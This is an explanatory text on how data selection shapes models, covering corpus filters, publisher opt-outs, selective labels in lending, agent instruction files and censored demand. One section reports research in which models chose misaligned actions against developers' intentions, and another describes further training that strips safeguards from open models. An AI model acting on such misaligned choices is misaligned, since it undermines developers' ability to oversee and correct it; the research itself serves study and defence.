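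### From crawl to corpus

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. One of the best documented is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released versions of C4 with and without its filters and examined what the filters removed. Together, the filters reduced the English part of the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion, or 11% of the original.

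The crawl is already selective. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. A server's location only roughly indicates where a page's author lives, but differences in hosting alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

C4's developers next filtered pages by language, keeping a page only if a program judged it to be English with a probability of at least 0.99. This threshold probably rejects many pages that mix languages or depart from standard English. Multilingual collections contain much less text in smaller languages than in English, and that text is noisier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of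 English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

C4's developers filtered text by its form, dropping lines without closing punctuation and documents of fewer than five sentences. Rules like these remove menus and buttons, but also some tables and verse. A blocklist discards any document that contains a forbidden word. A quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, and tends to exclude informal writing.

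Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text but usually keeps one, so the model still trains on the content, but less often. This should weaken the flooding described in the previous section when the copies are nearly identical, but have little effect when each site rewords the text. Some developers also add a safety filter to remove text on dangerous or unwanted subjects.

### Whose writing the older filters lost

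C4's blocklist was originally made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small hand-checked sample, 36% of the removed documents that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual.

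The audit also estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus. Applying the odds rule to the removal rates puts its share before the blocklist at about 0.11%. The blocklist cut that share by more than a third, but most of the scarcity existed before the list was applied. The crawl, the other filters or what people publish on web pages may have caused it. The dialect model learned from tweets, so it may also have missed some of the dialect in longer prose. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such text to serve minority groups poorly, but they audited the corpus and did not compare models trained with and without the list.

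Quality classifiers filter text in a less obvious way. To choose web text for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

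Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas received higher quality scores. With the other factors held constant, a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population, a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of local house prices was associated with an average score one percentage point higher. These effects are small, and the measured factors together explain only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made more difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food.

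The classifier's scores for articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets did not differ significantly, and it rated prize-winning poetry and drama below amateur fan fiction. The scores come from a copy of GPT-3's filter, so they show which writing the filter tends to reject, but not how GPT-3 would have differed without it.

Developers of open corpora still filter heavily, often in stages. The developers of Olmo 3, a 2025 open model, used 90% of their pretraining computation on Dolma 3, a broad and less filtered collection, and the rest on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more selective one. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled both collections and classified the documents by political leaning. Dolma 3 had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and Dolmino 3 had 1.66. The extra selection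 barely changed the political balance, though this comparison did not measure its effect on dialect or social class.

### Removing hazardous biology

Several leading developers say they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Users may therefore know almost nothing about a selection function that the developer knows exactly. O'Brien and colleagues built their own filter in the open to test whether removing text about dangerous biology makes a model safer.

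The filter's developers built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The stronger version of the filter dropped all the others. The weaker version did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. In that stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The classifier cleared almost half of the documents the blocklist had flagged, which fits the pattern of over-removal in C4.

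The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, and kept the total at 550 billion tokens by repeating some of the permitted documents. This is close to the comparison Ding proposed for Weibo, with a control for the amount of text. On one test of hazardous knowledge, which scored each possible answer separately, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

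The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added in post-training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much computation, but argue that good text would be harder for an attacker to obtain. The data and tests they used had cost their original makers more than $200,000.

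Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the question, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage used together. The tests were multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, so they do not directly measure whether a filtered model would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

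O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding biology documents rewritten to contain false facts. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models still learned enough about biological vocabulary from these documents to guess answers.

### Removing text about misbehaving AI

Specific facts about a virus appear in few documents, but a tendency to deceive or seek power could be learned from many kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up such tendencies from what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on AI risk. They used models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and compared training on unfiltered text with training on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of pretraining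 documents.

The main test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation, such as an AI system designing its successor, and offers one action that respects the developers' intentions and one misaligned action that does not. On questions drawn from articles and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

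Adding text reduced misaligned choices more than removing it did. Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face such situations and act well. Misaligned choices fell to 9% on the first set of questions and 6% on the second. The second figure is more convincing because the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first set and none for those in the second. Adding the documents and also filtering the corpus gave about the same result.

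General ability fell slightly. After post-training, the average score on seven general benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and between 45% and 47% for versions with the good examples. Each version was trained only once, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

The added examples still helped after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples.

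These results support the idea that writing about AI affects how a model completes a story about an AI assistant. They are weaker evidence about what a capable system would do in a real task, since the test offers two ready-made actions and the models are far smaller than current commercial ones. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so the drop from 45% to 31% cannot be attributed solely to removing hostile portrayals.

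However, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered model after post-training, although it had started out slightly worse, with 51% misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

### When toxic text makes correction easier

That suggestion comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They combined a fixed amount of "clean" text from C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each mixture. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the output less toxic.

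Simple methods included instructing the model to be respectful and two forms of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers, and in preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse ones. The researchers also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 for prompts from one test set, and the error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

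| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
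| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the text made the model less toxic, though the difference was small with supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so the fairest comparison is at similar prediction error. At an error of about 2.85, the 4chan model scored 8.2 for toxicity and the clean model scored 19.8. The benefit under steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text.

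Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other features, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those features too. Their results fit this explanation, since simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from internal activity in the model trained on the most 4chan text.

The result applies to small models and to one kind of unwanted text. Perspective API, an automatic tool, supplied the toxicity scores, and Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects the views of annotators who tend to perceive African American dialects as more toxic. The result also depends on somebody applying the correction, because the uncorrected model is more toxic.

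O'Brien and colleagues propose a speculative distinction that could reconcile these studies. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them can leave a model ignorant of it. A propensity such as rudeness can emerge without precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen it to avoid it. The AI-discourse experiment fits this distinction only partly, because filtering alone reduced misaligned choices, though good examples reduced them much further. A filter's effect depends on what it targets and on the training that follows, so developers need to test the filter and the later training together.

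### Publishers who opt out

Developers can only filter text that their crawlers collect. A website can place a file called robots.txt at its root to list which crawlers may visit which pages. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, when sites used it mainly to manage search engines and prevent server overload. Compliance is voluntary. A site can also refuse to send pages to a crawler that identifies itself, put its articles behind a paywall, or forbid AI training in its terms of service.

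Publishers have understandable reasons to withhold text from AI developers. Reporting is expensive, and a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot may never visit the site that paid for it. The *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles word for word and attributed invented articles to it. Blocking also lets publishers sell access to their text, and AI companies have signed licences worth hundreds of millions of dollars. People can still read the withheld articles, but leaving them out can skew a training set because the publishers who withhold text differ from those who do not.

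Website restrictions on AI crawlers began to increase in mid-2023, soon after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the crawler rules of about 14,000 web domains used in C4 and two other open corpora. Sites that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler accounted for about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

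These figures overstate the loss for any single developer, because the audit counted a site as restricted if it barred even one of the crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, those that barred Anthropic held 13.3%, and those that barred Meta held 4.1%. A company with a less familiar crawler could still collect text from sites that barred its better-known rivals.

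Later studies show that blocking remains concentrated in particular parts of the web. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The rate was just below 60% among the 500 most visited news sites and below 10% among leading retailers. Across the million most popular sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 2025 that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, as reported in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). That study also notes that the site owner may not have written the rule. Some owners switch on a setting or copy a file, and an earlier estimate is that publishing platforms and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files.

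### Reputable and unreliable sources

Blocking AI crawlers distorts the mix of sources if unreliable sites leave their pages open. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Differences in popularity do not fully explain the gap.

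The odds rule gives a rough estimate of the effect. More than half of the reputable sites barred GPTBot, and fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. If a crawl would otherwise collect 20 pages from reputable sites for every page from a misinformation site, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1, assuming GPTBot obeys the rules and blocking is unrelated to a site's size. The change for a given model could be smaller, because developers also buy licences, use older crawls and filter what they collect.

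A February 2026 report extends the comparison to politics. The Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, examined how much access 153 American news and political sites gave to 27 AI crawlers. According to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026), sites rated very low for accuracy were about 90% accessible, while sites rated high were less than 50% accessible. Centre-left sites were less than 40% accessible and far-right sites nearly 80%. The report's publishers, PSG Consulting and IFPG, conclude in their press release, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), that the largest source of training data "is structurally skewed along ideological and factual lines".

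Access rules alone cannot establish that conclusion, because they specify which sites a crawler may visit, not what a finished corpus contains. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they examined. RefinedWeb, whose crawls ended in February 2023, before the wave of blocking, had 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, while the newer Dolma 3 had 1.77. Blocking may account for some of the difference, but the two collections also have different sources and filters. Blocking could also shift a corpus to the right and still leave it leaning left.

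State outlets that leave their articles open to crawlers gain when other publishers opt out, as would any publisher that wants its views in training data. Nobody has yet measured how much publishers' opt-outs alone change a model's political answers.

### Training without the opted-out text

The effect on knowledge is easier to test. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. The collection still held pages from sites that had since opted out, because Common Crawl follows only the rules a site has in place on the day of the crawl. The removed documents contained 8% of the tokens.

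The researchers then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each version. Across ten general benchmarks, the model with all the text averaged 42.5% and the model without the opted-out text averaged 42.8%. The apparent gain comes from one benchmark, on resolving ambiguous pronouns. Without that benchmark, the second model is only about 0.3 points behind. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well, about another 4% of the tokens, gave an average of 42.6%.

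A likely reason is that blocking a domain doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* page. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the text.

The loss was clearer where the opted-out text had fewer substitutes. The model trained without this text did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims worded to mislead. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on permitted text and continued its pretraining with opted-out documents from particular fields added. The medical documents made a noticeable difference to its factual knowledge.

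The general benchmarks would miss some kinds of damage, such as a shift in a model's account of a political dispute towards the sources that stayed open. Models this small also may not retain much of the detail that distinguishes a good newspaper from a poor one. Republication helps less with original reporting that no other site has copied.

At least one large open project has accepted losing data to honour publishers' opt-outs. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, applied current crawler rules to older pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, removing text even when the publisher had opted out after it was collected. Publishers restricted GPTBot more than any other crawler, and the English data lost more tokens than the rest. A commercial developer can buy licences for the text it loses this way. A university group without the money for licences can fill the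 gap left by a blocked medical publisher only with republished copies.

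## Systems that see outcomes only for the cases they accept

A lender that uses a model to choose its borrowers sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. These outcomes are called selective labels. The lender loses data through its own decisions, whereas a censor or a publisher removes data before a system learns from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues, where the term originated. A judge can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing him. Similarly, a laboratory that tests only the molecules a model recommends gets no results for the others.

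Outcomes can be missing for most cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 53,367 became loans with known outcomes, and 8,644 of those loans (16.2%) defaulted. LendingClub rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate for all applicants could therefore be anything from 2.2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 88.6%, if none would have.

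The lender's records show only one of its two kinds of error. When it approves someone who defaults, the default is recorded and the next model can learn from it. But the records contain nothing to contradict the rejection of someone who would have repaid. Even a shop that sells out of umbrellas learns that demand was at least as high as its sales, whereas a rejection gives the lender no information about repayment.

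When the lender decides only from recorded features and uses a fixed cut-off, the data contain no outcomes for applicants below the cut-off, so the model has to extrapolate to them. If loan officers also rely on impressions they do not record, approved applicants may differ from rejected ones with the same features, which makes extrapolation even less reliable.

### Fitting, predicting and collecting

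Chien and colleagues describe such a system as a three-step loop. In each period, the lender fits a model to all the outcomes it has. It then predicts every applicant's probability of repaying and approves applicants whose probability is above 50%. Finally, it adds the outcomes of the approved loans to the data for the next model.

In their definition, the system censors applicants with features x if, from some period onward, every model rejects everyone with those features unless somebody intervenes. This is narrower than the two usual senses of the word because it refers to a type of case that stays out of the data permanently. The definition does not imply that the rejections are wrong, since some of these applicants would have defaulted, but the lender cannot tell them from those who would have repaid.

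A recording fault alone can start this. In one of their examples, the starting data include 100 people from a group that repays 70% of the time, well above the 50% cut-off. The records wrongly list 40% of the group's repayments, or 28 of the 70, as defaults. The apparent repayment rate is therefore 42%, and the model rejects the whole group. The lender then collects no more outcomes from the group, so the estimate stays at 42% even if someone fixes the fault the next day. Any error rate above 28.6% would have had the same effect, because it would have brought the apparent repayment rate below 50%.

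Uneven data quality is one of four causes that Chien and colleagues name, though they note there may be others. Another is an unrepresentative starting sample. American lenders once refused loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, so their records contain little evidence of whether people there would have repaid. Operational changes can also start the loop, as when a lender temporarily raises its cut-off during a recession and the applicants it drops never return to the data. The fourth cause is a shift in the population or in its recorded features. For example, if applicants no longer have to prove that they own a home, some owners will leave the question blank and the model may underrate them.

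People without a credit record are a familiar case because they often can't get the loan they need to build one. Chien and colleagues put their number in the United States at about 26 million, but the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, has since roughly halved the estimate behind that figure. The corrected number for December 2010 is 13.5 million adults, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025). AFSA's *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) reports that the number had fallen to 7.0 million by December 2020, though another 25.4 million people had a record but no credit score.

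### A group that disappears in simulation

Chien and colleagues measured the damage in simulations, where the researcher knows whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. Each simulated lender received 100 new applicants in each of 12 periods. One group made up 15% of applicants and, other things being equal, was more likely than the rest to repay. The researchers removed this group's repaid loans from the starting data, so the first model learned about the group only from its defaults.

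In the main setup, the lender approved 0% of the group. A lender that started with representative data approved 58.6%.

The lender would not have found the problem in its own performance figures. One common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.795 on the outcomes the lender had collected, but 0.671 on an unbiased sample of applicants. The lender with representative data measured an AUC of 0.779 on its own records, so a manager comparing that with 0.795 would have preferred the model that rejected the entire group.

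Courts and hospitals face the same difficulty when they evaluate AI systems. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the evaluation data comes from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

### Why fixed cut-offs learn too little

A fixed cut-off is a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same features. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, proved that a lender using only such rules can fail to find the best rule. This can happen when the lender's first rule is too strict and its learning method changes the model only in response to errors on the training data. If the model fits the accepted cases perfectly, it doesn't change, so the next rule rejects everyone the last one rejected. The lender never reaches the best rule,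 even if that rule is a simple cut-off.

The proof requires a perfect fit, which is rare in lending, but Kilbertus and colleagues found a similar problem when the fit was imperfect. They simulated a bank that makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only to applicants above some credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820. It fits a logistic regression to the repayments and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected. The model had to extrapolate from high scorers to everyone else, and its assumed shape did not fit their repayments. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The useless rules approved black and white applicants at equal rates, so they would have passed a fairness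 check of approval rates alone.

Repeated retraining can move a model away from the right answer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an example with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model has one adjustable number. Raising it makes the prediction more favourable for one type and less favourable for the other. The lender starts by accepting only the first type, which makes up 10% of applicants. Every outcome it collects is a repayment, so retraining raises the number to the highest value allowed. The best value for the whole population is the lowest. The model ends up making the most pessimistic prediction possible for the other 90% of applicants, although the lender has never seen one of them default.

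### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can break the loop through exploration, which means taking some actions that look inferior in order to learn their outcomes. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that data from an earlier rule is enough, in principle, to find the best rule if the earlier one met the coverage condition by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender can still approve everyone it expects to repay, and give the rest a chance of approval that is lower for those it considers less likely to repay. When it fits the next model, it gives more weight to outcomes from people who were unlikely to be approved. Approving every hundredth applicant below the cut-off could also provide coverage, without random selection.

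Kilbertus and colleagues tested exploration on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, by simulating 200 rounds of decisions about whom to release. The exploring rules did slightly worse at first, but after about 100 rounds they had produced more benefit on average, even counting the losses during learning. They also released white and non-white offenders at more similar rates. The researchers had to treat the recorded outcomes as complete, though they concede that earlier decisions had probably filtered this data too.

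Chien and colleagues compared exploration with another safeguard, recourse, in which the lender tells rejected applicants what to change to qualify. Uniform exploration approved 1% of rejected applicants at random. Weighted exploration also approved 1% but favoured people with the lowest predicted chance of repaying, because retraining alone is least likely to reach them. The table shows results for the main setup and gives the number of loans as a multiple of the number made without a safeguard.

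| Lender | Group approved | True AUC | Repaid loans | Defaulted loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.0% | 0.671 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uniform exploration | 14.6% | 0.738 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weighted exploration | 21.3% | 0.744 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.727 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Recourse and uniform exploration | 53.0% | 0.738 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Representative starting data | 58.6% | 0.777 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

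The approval rates probably understate how well the safeguards worked, because each reapplication seems to count as a new applicant. The lender using uniform exploration made more loans than the lender with no safeguard, but had a lower approval rate for all applicants (18.6% compared with 24.2%).

In two of Chien and colleagues' eight setups, weighted exploration approved only 1.2% of the group, while uniform exploration approved about 12%. This contradicts their statement that weighted exploration approved more of the group in every setup. Weighting works well when the model badly underrates the group, as it did in the main setup because the researchers had deleted all the group's repayments. But if the group is just below the cut-off, most of the extra loans go to other people.

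Exploration can also be very slow. If a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the lender approves 1% of all rejections at random, only one rejection in 10,000, on average, turns into a loan to someone in the group. After 10,000 rejections, there is still a 37% chance that the lender has made no such loan.

One loan would rarely change the model anyway. In the example of the recording fault, the old data shows 42 repayments in 100 loans. Raising the apparent rate to 50% would take another 40 loans, correctly recorded and repaid at the true rate of 70%. At one loan per 10,000 rejections, the lender would need about 400,000 rejections. If LendingClub had explored 1% of its 337,277 rejections in 2012, it would have made about 3,400 extra loans, about 34 of them to a group of this size.

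These experiments can harm both lenders and borrowers. People may take the offer of a loan as a sign that they can afford it, then default and damage their credit records. Weighted exploration directs this risk to the applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying. Random approval also treats people with identical applications differently, which a lender would find hard to justify to someone it had rejected. Chien and colleagues warn that in criminal justice, such treatment might violate the constitutional right to equal treatment. Kilbertus and colleagues also reject fully random decisions, which would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. But a lender that never explores harms the creditworthy applicants it keeps rejecting, whom no record identifies.

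Lenders have long tried to avoid these costs by inferring whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found that this improves credit scoring only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is more promising.

### Telling applicants how to qualify

Recourse avoids the lottery, because the same rules apply to everyone and applicants decide whether to act. For example, a lender might advise a rejected applicant to increase her savings by $500. If savings really make repayment more likely, she will be a better risk when she returns, and her loan will let the lender see whether someone from a group it had been rejecting repays. In the main setup, following the advice raised the average probability of repayment by 21.7 percentage points.

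That benefit depends on whether the advice concerns the causes of repayment. In a setup where applicants could change only features that did not directly affect repayment, their probability of repaying rose by just 3.2 points. Most of the improvement was in the model's prediction, not in the applicants' finances. In another setup, labelled "german", the advice lowered the probability by 32 points, so the lender was guiding people towards loans they were less able to repay.

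Some applicants cannot follow the advice. When Chien and colleagues slightly lowered the maximum value of a feature that applicants could improve, nobody in the affected group could change enough to qualify, so the system kept rejecting them all. Advice can also go out of date when the model is retrained. In the main setup, the retrained model again rejected 20.3% of the people who had done what the lender asked.

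The simulations assume that every rejected applicant follows the advice in full before reapplying, which makes recourse look better than it would be with real borrowers. Chien and colleagues recommend combining recourse with random approval when the lender does not know which features are causes. Random approvals will eventually include people who cannot act on any advice.

### When a fairness adjustment preserves the unfairness

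A lender that suspects its past decisions were prejudiced may adjust its model to treat groups equally. One standard, equal opportunity, requires it to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. But the lender knows who was creditworthy only among the people it approved. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model adjusted on such data can still be unfair across the full population of applicants, a problem they call residual unfairness.

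Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay. Past lenders approved all 100 in group A but only the 50 with the highest scores in group B. A new lender, whose records cover only approved applicants, sets a separate cut-off for each group so that it would approve 80% of the recorded repayers, which means 80 of 100 in A and 40 of 50 in B. The other 50 repayers in B all score below the cut-off, so the lender reports a rate of 80% for both groups when the true rate in B is 40%.

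Kallus and Zhou attribute this to "disparate benefit of the doubt". Past lenders approved people in group A with middling scores but required higher scores from group B. The people in group B who are recorded as repaying therefore have unusually high scores, so any cut-off looks more generous to the group than it is. Even perfectly accurate scores do not prevent this, because equal opportunity is an average over the mix of people in the data, and past approvals changed that mix. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a lender can compare overall approval rates without this problem, because those rates do not depend on repayment.

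Kallus and Zhou also examined records from New York's stop-and-frisk police programme. They trained a model to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon were innocent, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the population of each police precinct, the model still wrongly targeted 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that people of the same race in the same precinct have similar features whether or not the police stopped them. If officers picked out people who looked unusual for their neighbourhood, the true disparities could be larger or smaller.

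### Instructions that an AI agent never received

People who maintain AI agents face a version of the same problem. A coding agent typically loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, such as a rule to run the tests after each edit. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models how a person or program should choose what goes into the file. Each instruction adds to the cost of every session, and a long file can make the agent less likely to follow any particular instruction. The person or program chooses based on transcripts of past sessions.

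A transcript shows whether a loaded instruction was relevant, whether the agent followed it and sometimes whether following it did harm, but never what an absent instruction would have done. The curator learns about an absent instruction only when its absence causes a failure that a reviewer notices. This is still more than a lender learns about a rejected applicant.

How often reviewers notice that an instruction is missing is weak evidence of its value. Suppose they notice in 5% of sessions. The instruction may be relevant in 10% of sessions, with reviewers noticing half the failures, or in 50%, with reviewers noticing a tenth. The transcripts fit both possibilities, and even knowing which is true would not show how much the instruction helps. If reviewers are equally observant about every instruction, the curator can estimate what share of failures they miss from one instruction that was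 in the file for only some sessions.

Liu and colleagues prove that deleting the instructions an agent ignores can remove the most useful ones. In their example, two instructions are each relevant in half of all sessions. The agent follows one of them 10% of the time and gains 1 unit each time it does. It follows the other 80% of the time and loses 0.05 units each time. Given enough sessions, the deletion rule almost certainly removes the useful instruction and keeps the harmful one, which is worse than having no instructions at all. With only the useful instruction in the file, the agent would have followed it half the time, for a net gain of about 0.25 units per session.

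Reports of harm are a better guide. If every instruction either always helps or always harms, deleting an instruction the first time a reviewer flags harm never removes a useful one. Liu and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions about how harmful delay and useless instructions are, it is best to wait for two sightings within a set number of sessions before adding an instruction.

Even with unlimited transcripts, no one can tell whether an instruction is worth its cost unless somebody also measures the gains. Liu and colleagues prove this with two cases that produce identical transcripts. The instruction brings in more than it costs in one case and less in the other, so any method that chooses from transcripts alone must keep losing value in at least one of them.

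The results about missing feedback are theorems. The experiments with language models tested only the effect of long files. In them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed about 24 relevant instructions per task when the file held 200 instructions and only 4 when it held 3,200.

A curator who can measure gains still has to explore by loading candidate instructions in batches and recording what each instruction contributes. This is slow if people must approve every change. With a limit of four edits per review period, each batch can contain only two instructions, because replacing a batch takes two removals and two additions. Trying 256 candidates would therefore take 128 batches.

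## Demand and waiting times cut off by the system's own limits

Sales records, unlike rejected loan applications, give at least partial information about what is missing. A shop's daily sales are min(D, A), the smaller of demand D and stock A. If anything is left at closing time, sales equal demand. If the stock runs out, the shop cannot tell whether one more customer would have bought something or fifty more. The same thing happens when a cloud provider runs out of capacity or a program stops waiting for a server to respond, because the system's own limit determines what it can learn.

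### How stock spirals downward

Suppose a shop's daily demand for umbrellas is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. The shop stocks 60 a day and sells out on 40% of days. The manager wants to stock the average demand. She leaves out the sell-out days, because she does not know what demand was on those days, and gets an average of 30 from the rest. She then stocks 30, so the shop sells out on 70% of days and the remaining days average 15. If she repeats this, her next two estimates are 7.5 and 3.75, although demand has not changed.

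The bias at any stock level A is the true mean minus the average demand on days when demand did not exceed the stock:

bias = E[D] − E[D | D ≤ A] = P(D > A) × (E[D | D > A] − E[D | D ≤ A])

At a stock of 60, this is 0.4 × (80 − 30) = 20, and at a stock of 30 it rises to 0.7 × (65 − 15) = 35, so each cut in stock makes the next estimate worse.

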